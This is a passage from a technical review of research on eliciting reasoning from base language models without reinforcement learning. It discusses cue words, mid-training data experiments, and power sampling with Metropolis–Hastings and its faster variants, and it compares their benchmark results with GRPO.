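With the cue, untrained Olmo-3-7B was as accurate as it was after about 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, which use 51,200 checked answers. For Qwen3-14B, the cue matched about 50 steps. Finding a cue takes 20 × 30 × 16 = 9,600 answers, none of which need checking. Further training with the cue added little for these two models, and ordinary GRPO caught up. Qwen3-4B gained more, reaching in 100 steps with the cue the accuracy that ordinary GRPO reached in 300. All of these runs trained on MATH problems with answers capped at 4,096 tokens, so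 they do not show how much a longer run on harder problems could add to the cue's effect.

A direct edit to the weights can have much the same effect as these runs. Wang and colleagues changed one matrix W in the last layer of the network to make the cue more probable while disturbing ordinary text as little as possible. If G is the gradient of the cue's log-probability with respect to W, and C is the average of hhᵀ over the inputs h that the layer receives on ordinary text, the best direction for the change is

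ΔW ∝ G · C⁻¹

The factor C⁻¹ shrinks the change in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. G was estimated from ten problems, and the change was scaled until the cue had a probability of 0.95. Without RL or checked answers, the edited models reached about the same accuracy as when the cue was supplied. Olmo-3-7B's perplexity on web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 0.04%.

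### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

Most of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data open with "Okay", so the word may work as a cue because the model has so often seen reasoning follow it. To test the idea, Wang and colleagues went back to the model as it stood at the end of ordinary pretraining and repeated a shortened mid-training of 10 billion tokens on three versions of the data:

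- The *base mix* was the original text.
- In the *rename mix*, "chicken" replaced every "okay".
- The *redirect mix* made the same replacement and also put "Okay," in place of the label "Question:" in a collection of short questions and answers.

The order of the documents and the random seed were the same each time. These are the MATH-500 scores of the three resulting models, with each word placed after a blank line:

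| Opening | Base mix | Rename mix | Redirect mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

On an algebra problem, the base-mix model followed "Chicken" with an invented puzzle about chicken nuggets. The rename-mix model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still used "chicken" to mean a bird or a food in ordinary sentences. After the redirect, the model followed "Okay" with an unrelated question and answer. Retraining on the full 100-billion-token mix gave the same result at higher accuracy, with "Chicken" at 76.9% and "Okay" at 75.1%.

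The effect also appeared with other words and another model. Replacing "alright" with "duck" raised the score for "Duck" from 4.6% to 35.3%. In SmolLM3-3B, where reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the tokens, renaming raised the score for "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. Instructions in the prompt can acquire their effect in the same way. After "duck duck goose" replaced "step by step" throughout Olmo's data, "Think duck duck goose" scored 16.5%, up from 6.4%, and "Think step by step" scored 14.9%.

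"Okay" kept its effect after the renaming, even though the new mid-training data no longer contained the word. The cue already helped Olmo-3-7B at the end of ordinary pretraining, so some of the association must come from earlier text. A word can also work without opening many traces. "Hmm" begins 13 of the 148,607 traces, and it scored 30.4% on the base mix, close to "Okay".

The experiment shows that training data determines which words lead into reasoning. All three mixes kept the traces and changed only the words around them, so the experiment does not show where the ability to reason comes from. A mix without the traces would test that.

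### What "untrained" means for recent base models

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of Olmo-3-7B's 100-billion-token mid-training mix. Five of the synthetic sources under the heading "Thinking", including traces from Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini, come to about 6.5 billion tokens. QwQ is an RL-trained reasoning model, so Olmo-3-7B's base model learned partly by imitating the output of RL on another model, much as a distilled model does. It is "untrained" only in the sense that nobody has applied RL to it directly.

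Few developers publish their data in such detail, so for most base models the evidence is indirect. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted how often models write "wait", a word that reasoning models use when they reconsider a step. These are the rates for base models on MATH-500 problems:

| Base model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, end of pretraining | 0.04 |
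| Olmo-3-7B, after mid-training | 4.03 |
| MiMo-7B (Xiaomi) | 4.95 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.18 |
| Qwen3.5, four sizes | 0.93 to 1.96 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.16 |
| Qwen3, 8B to 30B | 0 to 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | below 0.01 |

The data for MiMo and SmolLM3 are known to include reasoning material. OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, had synthetic mathematics in its mid-training mix, some of it written by GPT-4o, but *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists no reasoning traces among the sources. Use of such traces has since grown. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), synthetic reasoning trajectories make up about half of an 850-billion-token reasoning category in that model's mid-training data.

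Qwen3 is the hardest case, and it matters most here because both Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues rely on it. Its base models' behaviour after a cue suggests that they have read traces, although they almost never write "wait" unprompted. When Qwen3-14B starts with "Alright" and a comma, the share of its answers with a phrase such as "wait", "hmm" or "hold on" rises from 1% to 45%. Kou and colleagues found that RL left "wait" rare in 17 of 18 runs from base models that lacked it. The exception began from Qwen3-4B, which Zhang and colleagues also trained with RL, and their trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in this base model, since the published description of its pretraining mentions a larger share of reasoning and synthetic data in one stage. The description does not make clear whether that data included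 traces.

Cues do much less for the two older base models that Wang and colleagues tried. They found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best cues for Qwen2.5-Math-7B added only two to three points. "Okay" after a blank line lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 63.3% to 60.0%. This fits the view that cues draw on traces in the training data, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B also has less to gain because it already writes out solutions without help. RL can still appear to improve it a great deal. Kou and colleagues measured the same base model at 16.9% on MATH-500 and raised it to 76.0% with GRPO, and the final model never wrote "wait". The apparent gain from RL can depend heavily on the prompt and settings used for the base model, since the same weights started at 16.9% in one study and 63.3% in the other.

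Training small models from scratch avoids the uncertainty about data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trains models of 100 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems, with separate portions for pretraining, mid-training and the later stages. All the data used to train each model before RL is therefore known, but the models and problems are far simpler than those in the cue experiments.

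## Power sampling: drawing whole answers by a power of their probability

Karan and Du changed how the base model samples the whole answer, whereas a fixed cue changes only the first two tokens. In their conference talk, they reasoned that if RL mostly sharpens a base model, researchers should be able to write down a sharpened distribution and sample from it directly. They chose the power distribution and approximated it with *power sampling*, which repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer. On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics-focused base model, from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO. The work first appeared in October 2025, and Karan and Du presented it with the same main claims in a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

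### The power distribution

If p(x) is the probability that the base model writes the complete answer x, the power distribution is

π_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z, where Z = Σ p(x′)^α over all possible answers x′

At α = 1 this is the base model's own distribution. As α grows, more of the probability goes to answers that were already likely, and in the limit only the most likely answer remains. Karan and Du mostly used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

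The effect is much stronger for long answers. Suppose two 700-token answers differ by 0.01 in average log-probability per token. The one with the higher average is then e^7, or about 1,100, times as likely under the base model. At α = 4, it is e^28, or more than a trillion, times as likely.

Sampling exactly from this distribution is infeasible. The constant Z is a sum over every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. A language model writes one token at a time, and choosing the next token with the right probability would require knowing the probability of every possible continuation.

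### Why low temperature gives a different distribution

Low-temperature sampling at τ = 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time. The two methods give different weights to a candidate next token v. Write p(v, f) for the probability of v followed by a particular future f, meaning a complete continuation to the end of the answer:

- Low temperature: (Σ p(v, f))^α
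- Power distribution: Σ p(v, f)^α

Both sums run over all futures f. Low temperature adds up the futures and then sharpens the total, whereas the power distribution sharpens each future and then adds them up. Dividing the second expression by the first leaves a *look-ahead factor*:

L(v) = Σ p(f | v)^α

A token's weight under the power distribution is therefore its low-temperature weight multiplied by L(v). Because α is greater than 1, L(v) is at most 1. It equals 1 if the token has only one possible continuation, and N^(1−α) if it has N equally likely ones. Power sampling and low-temperature sampling agree at a position only if every candidate token has the same look-ahead factor.

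They can disagree, as the following example shows. It is adapted from one by Karan and Du so that the probabilities add up to 1. The model writes two tokens, each either "a" or "b". It writes "ab" with probability 0.45, "ba" with 0.275 and "bb" with 0.275, and it never writes "aa". Its first token is therefore "a" with probability 0.45 and "b" with probability 0.55.

At α = 2, low temperature squares these two numbers to 0.2025 and 0.3025 and rescales them, so "a" comes first with probability 0.2025 / 0.505 = 0.40. The power distribution squares the probabilities of the three complete answers, which gives 0.2025, 0.0756 and 0.0756, so "a" comes first with probability 0.2025 / 0.3538 = 0.57. The look-ahead factors are 1 for "a" and 0.5 for "b".

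| Answer | Base model | Low temperature (τ = 0.5) | Power distribution (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 45% | 40% | 57% |
| ba | 27.5% | 30% | 21% |
| bb | 27.5% | 30% | 21% |

Low temperature made the most likely answer less likely than it was in the base model, because it favoured the first token with the larger total probability.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that the difference between low-temperature sampling and power sampling can be arbitrarily large. In their construction, an answer can begin with one of two tokens. The less likely token has a single continuation, while the more likely token spreads its probability evenly over many. If the two tokens have probabilities of 25% and 75%, the more likely one has ten continuations, and α = 4, then low-temperature sampling picks the less likely token 1.2% of the time and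 power sampling picks it 92.5% of the time. The second figure approaches 100% as the more likely token's number of continuations grows.

Karan and Du argue that this makes the power distribution better suited to reasoning. A token that leads to one likely continuation gains weight, and a token that leads to many unlikely ones loses it, so the choice of token depends on what is likely to follow. They describe this as a bias towards planning. Like any sharpening, it helps only where the base model's likely solutions tend to be correct.

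### Sampling by proposal and rejection

To approximate the power distribution, Karan and Du used the *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, a method from the 1950s for sampling from a distribution π when only the ratios between its probabilities are known. It belongs to a family called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which a long series of random changes gradually produces samples from the target. The algorithm keeps a current answer x and repeats three steps:

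1. Propose a new answer x′ by changing x at random. The probability of proposing x′ from x is q(x′ | x).
2. Compute R = [π(x′) / π(x)] · [q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)].
3. Replace x with x′ if R is at least 1. Otherwise replace it with probability R and keep x the rest of the time.

The first part of R favours answers that are more likely under the target. The second part corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. Once the answers follow the target distribution, the two parts together make moves from x to x′ exactly as frequent as moves from x′ to x, so further steps don't change the distribution. The constant Z cancels because it appears in both π(x′) and π(x).

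In Karan and Du's version, each proposal keeps the current answer up to a random cut, and the base model rewrites everything after it at temperature 1/α. Zhou and colleagues explain that the sampler eventually converges to the target distribution because a cut at the very start can turn any answer into any other, and because the sampler can also keep its current answer. This guarantee doesn't bound the number of steps needed, which can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

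### What the acceptance rule rewards

With proposals at temperature 1/α, most of R cancels. Let S_t(x) be the sum, over every token v in the vocabulary, of the probability of v at position t raised to the power α:

S_t(x) = Σ p(v | x₁, …, x_{t−1})^α

Low-temperature sampling raises each probability to the power α and divides by this sum, so the chance of rewriting the tokens after the cut as x′ is the product of p(x′_t | …)^α / S_t(x′) over those positions. The chance of the reverse rewrite is the same product for x. In R, the terms p(x′_t | …)^α from the proposal cancel those from the target, and the same happens for x. The text before the cut is identical in both answers and cancels too. What remains is

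R = ∏ S_t(x′) / S_t(x), over the rewritten positions t

The ratio at the first rewritten position is always 1, because the two answers share the text before it.

S_t is near 1 where the model is almost certain of the next token and small where it is undecided. At α = 4, S_t is 0.96 where one token has probability 0.99, 0.66 where two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.125 where two tokens are equally likely. If the new version differs from the old one only in having one such even choice where the old one was certain, the sampler accepts the change one time in eight. The rule therefore favours solutions that pass through fewer points of uncertainty, and it does not penalise an arithmetic mistake that the model makes confidently.

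In the two-token example, suppose the current answer is "ba" and the proposal is "ab". After "b", both tokens have probability 0.5, so S is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. After "a", "b" is certain, so S is 1. The ratio R is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so the sampler always accepts this change. For the reverse change, R is 0.5, so the sampler accepts it half the time.

These rules leave the power distribution unchanged because moves between two answers are equally likely in each direction. The sampler has the answer "ab" with probability 0.572, proposes "ba" with probability 0.30 and accepts with probability 0.5, so it moves from "ab" to "ba" with probability 0.572 × 0.30 × 0.5 ≈ 0.086. The probability of the reverse move is 0.214 × 0.40 × 1 ≈ 0.086. If the first draft comes from low-temperature sampling and every step redraws the whole answer, the probability that "a" comes first rises from 0.40 to 0.52 after one step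 and 0.56 after two, approaching 0.57. Real answers have hundreds of positions and far more alternatives, so this example doesn't show how quickly the sampler converges on them.

### Building the answer block by block

Starting with a complete random answer and trying to repair it would take many steps. Karan and Du therefore lengthen the answer by 192 tokens at a time, for up to 16 blocks or 3,072 tokens:

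1. The base model adds a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, including earlier blocks, and the base model rewrites everything from there to the end of the current block.
3. The acceptance rule decides whether to keep the new version.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model adds the next block.

The answer may end before the limit if the model writes its end-of-text token. The model writes many alternatives along the way, but power sampling outputs a single answer. It keeps or rejects each alternative using only the model's own probabilities.

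Most of the cost lies in the rewriting. When the text is k blocks long and each block has B tokens, a random cut rewrites kB/2 tokens on average, and the sampler does this N times. Summing over all T/B blocks of an answer of T tokens gives

total ≈ N·T² / (4B)

Dividing by T gives N·T / (4B), the number of tokens generated relative to writing the answer once. With N = 10, B = 192 and T = 679, the average answer length in tokens on MATH-500, this ratio is 6,790 / 768 = 8.84, which matches the multiple Karan and Du report.

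That figure is somewhat low. The approximation drops an N/4 term from the exact sum over blocks. That term adds 2.5 and the first draft of each block adds 1, so the true multiple is about 12.

The multiple also grows in proportion to the answer's length. By the same formula, an answer of the full 3,072 tokens takes 40 times as much computation as a single pass. An answer of 6,700 tokens, the average that Olmo-3-7B wrote after its opening cue, would take 87 times as much. Larger blocks reduce the computation, but each one is a bigger jump and may need more rewriting steps.

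Karan and Du compare the compute for power sampling on MATH-500 with that of one epoch of GRPO, meaning one pass through a training set of the same size with eight answers per problem. But training happens once, while power sampling needs the extra compute for every question. One epoch with 16 answers to each of MATH's 7,500 training problems produces 120,000 answers. Power sampling generates 8.84 times as much text as normal sampling, so it matches that total after about 13,600 questions. Including the compute for weight updates and any further epochs would favour the sampler.

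The main practical objection to the method has been its speed. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues argue that MCMC is too slow for wide use and report a sampler with less than a tenth of its latency.

### Results on four benchmarks

Karan and Du tested two base models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, along with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. They compared each with a version they trained by GRPO on the MATH training problems. They used MATH-500, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

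The fourth benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 general requests, such as writing an email or a film review. GPT-4-turbo compares each response with one from a reference model, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for length. These are the scores in percent:

| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
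| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct**, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
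| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

Power sampling beat ordinary sampling in all twelve comparisons and low-temperature sampling in eleven. On MATH-500 it came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models. It beat GRPO on HumanEval and AlpacaEval for all three models. On GPQA it beat GRPO only for Phi, by a single question.

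AlpacaEval matters to Karan and Du's argument because no automatic checker exists for its requests, so RL with verifiable rewards cannot train on them directly. For this benchmark they rewrote text at temperature 0.5 instead of 0.25. The acceptance ratio then keeps an extra factor, the square of the new text's probability divided by the old text's, because proposals at this temperature raise token probabilities to only half the target's power.

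The scores come from small samples. Every HumanEval score matches a whole number of problems out of 164, which suggests that each method wrote one answer per problem. If so, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94 problems with power sampling and 88 after GRPO training. The standard error of a single score is about two points on MATH-500, three and a half on GPQA and four on HumanEval.

### How much of the gap low temperature closes

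Much of the improvement comes from low temperature, which adds no cost. For the two Qwen models, the recovered gaps are:

| Benchmark | Model | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 86% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 117% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 126% |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62% | 92% |
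| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 53% |

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO added 28.9 points. Low temperature recovered 19.4 of these, and the proposals and rejections recovered another 5.8. The 5.8 points better measure what power sampling itself contributes, because without rewriting steps the sampler is low-temperature sampling.

Using ordinary sampling at temperature 1 as the baseline also makes the whole gap look large. Few people would run a base model on mathematics that way, and the table has no row for greedy decoding. If the baseline were the 63.3% that Wang and colleagues measured for the same base model, GRPO's gain would shrink from 28.9 points to about 15.

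The comparisons on HumanEval and GPQA are different because GRPO trained only on mathematics, so its gains on code and science are side effects. A recovery above 100% on HumanEval means that power sampling beat a model that had no RL on code. A model trained with code rewards would be harder to match.

### A second measurement

Zhou and colleagues ran the same sampler again as a baseline for their own method, averaging over eight runs. They used the same settings on MATH-500. On HumanEval they set α to 5, and on GPQA they doubled the length limit and the block size. These are the points that power sampling gained over low temperature in the two studies:

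| Model | MATH-500: 2025, re-run | HumanEval: 2025, re-run | GPQA: 2025, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +5.8, +4.8 | +6.1, +4.0 | +3.6, −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.8, +5.1 | +9.8, +2.5 | +1.5, −0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | +3.0, +3.8 | +14.7, +2.7 | +7.1, −0.7 |

The gain on mathematics remained and was only slightly smaller for the Qwen models. The gain on code fell to between 2.5 and 4 points, and the gain on GPQA disappeared. The original GPQA results were probably mostly luck, since a lead of 3.6 points there is a difference of seven questions.

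The original study and the re-run differ most in their scores for ordinary sampling. Phi scored 21.3% on HumanEval in the original and 40.5% in the re-run. Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8% on MATH-500 in the original and 35.9% in the re-run, although its low-temperature scores in the two studies are within a point of each other. If the re-run's 35.9% and GRPO's 74.0% are both right, low temperature closes 69% of the gap between them and power sampling closes 83%.

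Zhou and colleagues also tested newer models. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 58.5% with ordinary sampling, 77.3% with low temperature and 79.5% with power sampling, a gain of 2.2 points over low temperature. On the 2026 AIME, averaged over 64 runs, power sampling raised the same model's score from 6.4% to 9.5%, a larger gain in proportion, though both scores are low. Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling gave no gain over ordinary sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

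### Likelihood, length and repeated attempts

Karan and Du also compared the MATH-500 answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote with ordinary sampling, with power sampling and after GRPO. For each answer, they computed the average log-probability per token under the original base model. The GRPO answers cluster tightly at the highest values. The power-sampled answers are slightly lower and more spread out, and the ordinary answers are lowest.

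A related measure, the average *negative entropy* of the next-token probabilities, gave similar results. It is higher when the model is more certain at each step. Both GRPO and power sampling produced answers in regions where the base model is confident.

RL on mathematics thus moved this model towards solutions that the base model already found likely, as sharpening predicts. Reweighting by correctness would produce a similar shift if correct solutions tend to be the likely ones, so the likelihoods are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Karan and Du note that maximising likelihood is not the best way to improve reasoning. They tried a range of α values on MATH-500 and found the highest accuracy at 4, with little change beyond 2. In their talk, they said that how far sharpening dominates can depend on the setting.

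Total probability falls with every token added, so favoring likely texts could also have produced short answers. Wang and Zhou had found that picking the branch with the highest total probability did worse than greedy decoding. Power sampling did not shorten answers, which averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model and 671 for the GRPO model. This may be because the sampler mostly compares drafts of the same length, since each stage extends the text to a fixed number of tokens.

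GRPO lengthened the answers of the RL-trained comparison model by about 12%, to roughly a page of working. The study did not include a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens.

On MATH-500, power sampling has a higher pass@k than GRPO at every k above 1. GRPO's pass@k levels off as k grows, while power sampling's stays above the base model's at small k and matches it at large k. The pattern is the same on GPQA. On HumanEval, GRPO stays ahead of the base model up to k = 16, possibly because a programming problem accepts many different solutions. Karan and Du used α = 1.67 for the HumanEval curve, a different setting from the one in the accuracy table.

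The comparison is per attempt and doesn't account for tokens used. Ten power-sampled answers use at least as many tokens as 88 ordinary ones, so with the same number of tokens the base model would be much further along its own curve. The result still shows that sharpening need not reduce variety as much as GRPO does.

The two methods' solutions also differ, even though their accuracy matches. One printed example asks for the remainder when −11,213,141 is divided by 18. The power-sampled answer divides, finds a remainder of 5 for the positive number and correctly gives 13. The GRPO model adds up the digits, a shortcut that works for 9 but not for 18, and gets 4. Karan and Du chose their examples, so this one does not show which method makes such mistakes more often.

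### Limits of the comparison

The Phi results are weak evidence about base models or RL. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct was already instruction-tuned, although the study groups it with the base models. GRPO raised its score by only 0.6 points on MATH-500, the benchmark it was trained for, and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Karan and Du chose the training settings to avoid instability, and the model evidently learned little from the run. Power sampling's largest reported gains over RL (59.8 points) and over ordinary sampling (51.9 points) both come from this model on HumanEval. In the re-run, the gain over ordinary sampling was 24.4 points.

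The two Qwen models give a fairer test, though a narrow one. Both are seven-billion-parameter models from the same family, and their GRPO runs used only the MATH training problems. A longer run or a wider set of problems might have produced a larger gap.

Karan and Du also chose α after looking at accuracy on MATH-500, the benchmark they used for their main results. This probably raised their reported accuracy only slightly, because accuracy changes little once α exceeds 2.

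It is less clear whether the gains come from the power distribution. Two rewriting steps per block raised accuracy on MATH-500 by three to four points, and going from two steps to ten added at most that much again. Accuracy stayed level beyond ten. This plateau could mean that the sampler has reached its target distribution, or that it is stuck on a single line of reasoning and rejects nearly every change. Talwar and colleagues argue that the second explanation fits better and that the sampler works as a search for likely texts.

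## Faster power samplers, and whether they reach their target

Karan and Du's sampler generates about twelve tokens for every token it keeps on MATH-500, and it must finish each rewrite before starting the next. Later samplers try to reach the same power distribution faster, and their developers report speed-ups of up to 17 times with equal or better accuracy. Talwar and colleagues argue that neither the original sampler nor its successors get close to the power distribution within a realistic amount of computation. If so, the gains in accuracy must come from something else.

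### Estimating the look-ahead factor

Under the power distribution, a token's weight is its low-temperature weight multiplied by the look-ahead factor L(v), a sum over every possible continuation. Ji and colleagues rewrite this sum as an average over continuations f that the base model itself writes after the token v:

L(v) = average of p(f | v)^(α−1)

The exponent falls from α to α − 1 because the base model already produces each continuation with probability p(f | v). A sampler can therefore estimate L(v) from a few trial continuations, called *rollouts*. The practical version applies this to blocks of text:

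1. Take eight candidates for the next piece of the answer.
2. Write eight rollouts from each candidate with the base model, looking ahead up to 192 tokens.
3. Estimate L for each candidate from its rollouts.
4. Choose a candidate with probability proportional to its low-temperature weight times the estimate.

These probabilities are ratios of noisy averages, so computing them from a small number of rollouts biases them. Ji and colleagues reduce the bias by recomputing the estimate with each rollout left out in turn and combining the estimates. Without this correction, accuracy fell by an average of 4.3%.

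They illustrate the look-ahead factor with a toy model that works out 2 + 2. The model starts with a guess 60% of the time and a plan 40% of the time. It is right 55% of the time after a guess and 95% of the time after a plan. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling starts with the plan only 16.5% of the time. Applying the look-ahead factor, which is 0.81 for the plan and 0.13 for the guess, raises the plan's share to 55% and overall accuracy from 74% to 86%.

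On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for the original sampler. The smallest speed-up was on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 0.63 minutes to 0.25. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.8%, compared with 74.8% for the original sampler and 78.5% for GRPO. The method did best on code, where it raised HumanEval scores from 62.2% to 75.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 56.7% to 79.3% for Qwen2.5-32B. For the two 7B Qwen models, the original sampler's scores are identical to those Karan and Du published, so the one-point difference on MATH-500 is probably between runs from different studies.

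### A population of partial answers

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) to grow 64 partial answers side by side instead of repeatedly rewriting one. Each answer grows one token at a time at temperature 1/α and has a weight that starts at 1. At every token, the sampler multiplies this weight by S_t, the sum of the next-token probabilities after each is raised to the power α, which the original sampler also uses to decide acceptance. An answer therefore loses weight whenever the model spreads probability across several possible next tokens.

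After a while, a few answers hold most of the weight. The *effective sample size* measures how far this has gone:

ESS = 1 / Σ W_i²

Here W_i is the weight of answer i, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The ESS is 64 when all the weights are equal and 4 when four answers share all the weight equally. The sampler checks the ESS every 64 tokens. If it has fallen below 32, the sampler copies the partial answers with large weights, drops those with small ones and makes all the weights equal again. At the end it draws one answer at random according to the weights. The exponent rises gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, so that early differences do not eliminate most of the partial answers.

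Answering a MATH-500 question took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as with ordinary sampling, compared with 16 to 28 times for the original sampler. The largest speed-up was 17.6 times, for Qwen2.5-7B. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 76.1%, around a point above the original sampler's published scores. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 87.6%, compared with 81.5%. Without copying and dropping partial answers, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 76.2% to 72.6%.

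### Rewriting where the model is undecided

The original sampler picks the position for each rewrite uniformly at random. Most positions lie in the middle of a calculation or a sentence, where a rewrite changes only details and leaves the choice of approach alone. Zhou and colleagues keep the accept-or-reject procedure but choose position t with probability proportional to

max(0, h_t − h_{t−1})⁴

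where h_t is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at t. Rewrites therefore tend to start where the model has just become less certain. An extra factor in the acceptance rule compensates for the uneven choice of positions, so the target distribution stays the same.

To test whether jumps in entropy mark real decisions, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the starting positions of rewrites without telling it which sampler had chosen them. On MATH-500, it labeled 19.6% of the positions chosen by entropy jumps as a choice of method or an intermediate goal, compared with 5.6% of those chosen uniformly. Most rewrites began elsewhere, and a single model's labels are an imperfect measure.

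The change raised MATH-500 accuracy from 73.1% to 79.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 67.4% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B-Base gained only 0.7 points, which is within noise. Each answer took about as long as with the original sampler.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy mainly to save time. Its sampler skips any block in which no token's entropy exceeds a threshold. In the other blocks, it starts rewrites near the high-entropy tokens and proposes five versions at once. One variant rewrites only the current block and ran 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast as the original on MATH-500, and up to 12.6 times as fast on HumanEval. A second variant can also rewrite earlier blocks and ran 1.1 to 4.5 times as fast on MATH-500.

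The headline accuracy on MATH-500, 75.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is the best result from four thresholds in a single run. Over eight runs with the recommended thresholds, the variant that can go back averaged about 74.5% and the faster one averaged 73.0% to 73.8%. The original sampler averaged 72.1%, which is 2.7 points below its published score. On HumanEval and GPQA, the differences at these thresholds were within noise.

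### What the speed-ups measure

Zhou and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the rollout and population samplers and ran all the methods under the same conditions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| Sampler | Accuracy in its own study | Accuracy in the side-by-side run | Reported speed relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original power sampling | 74.8% | 73.1% | 1× |
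| Scalable Power Sampling (rollouts) | 75.8% | 78.2% | 11× |
| Power-SMC (population) | 76.1% | 78.9% | 12× |
| Rewriting at entropy jumps | 79.0% | 79.0% | about 1× |

In the side-by-side run, the two samplers meant to be faster were more accurate than their developers had reported, but Power-SMC took about as long as the original sampler, and the rollout method took nearly twice as long.

The likely explanation is parallel computation. Power-SMC generates 64 tokens for each one it keeps, over five times as many as the original sampler. A graphics processor that handles one question at a time can write 64 partial answers almost as quickly as one, whereas the original sampler must finish each rewrite before starting the next. If the processor is already working on many questions, it has no spare capacity, and the total number of tokens matters more. Guo and colleagues' faster variant also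 generated more tokens than the original sampler but finished sooner. At its lowest threshold, it generated about 27 tokens for each one it kept on MATH-500 and was 3.5 times faster. These methods reduce the wait for a single answer, but not necessarily the computation needed to serve many users.

### Evidence that the samplers miss their target

Talwar and colleagues studied how each sampler behaves with a realistic amount of computation. The rollout method averages p(f | v)^(α−1), which varies enormously between long continuations. If two continuations have log-probabilities of −100 and −110, then at α = 4 the more likely one counts e^30, or about ten trillion, times as much. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the most likely rollout. The sampler nearly always picks the candidate whose best rollout has the highest probability, and changing α makes little difference.

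The population sampler quickly loses variety. In a run with 64 partial answers at α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each reset. By the end, all the answers descended from only six beginnings. Talwar and colleagues also compared the likelihoods of the sampler's answers to one MATH-500 question at α = 1.5, 2 and 4. A sampler that reached the power distribution would produce likelier answers as α grew, but the likelihoods stayed in the same narrow band.

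They ran the original sampler for 400 rewriting steps and found that at high α the answer stopped changing. They argue that the sampler accepts a rewrite essentially whenever the new text is more likely, as a simple search would. This argument is weaker than the other two because the likelihoods of the old and new text mostly cancel out of the acceptance rule.

The side-by-side results give better evidence about the original sampler. Uniform rewriting and rewriting at entropy jumps have the same target, so they would be equally accurate if both reached it. Their accuracies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B differ by about six points, far more than chance would explain, so at least one of the samplers is well short of the target after ten steps per block.

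Guo and colleagues' sampler leaves out the factor that would correct for its uneven choice of positions, so it only approximates the power distribution. Even so, the variant that can go back to earlier blocks produced answers that were both more probable and more accurate than the original sampler's.

### Picking the most likely of several answers

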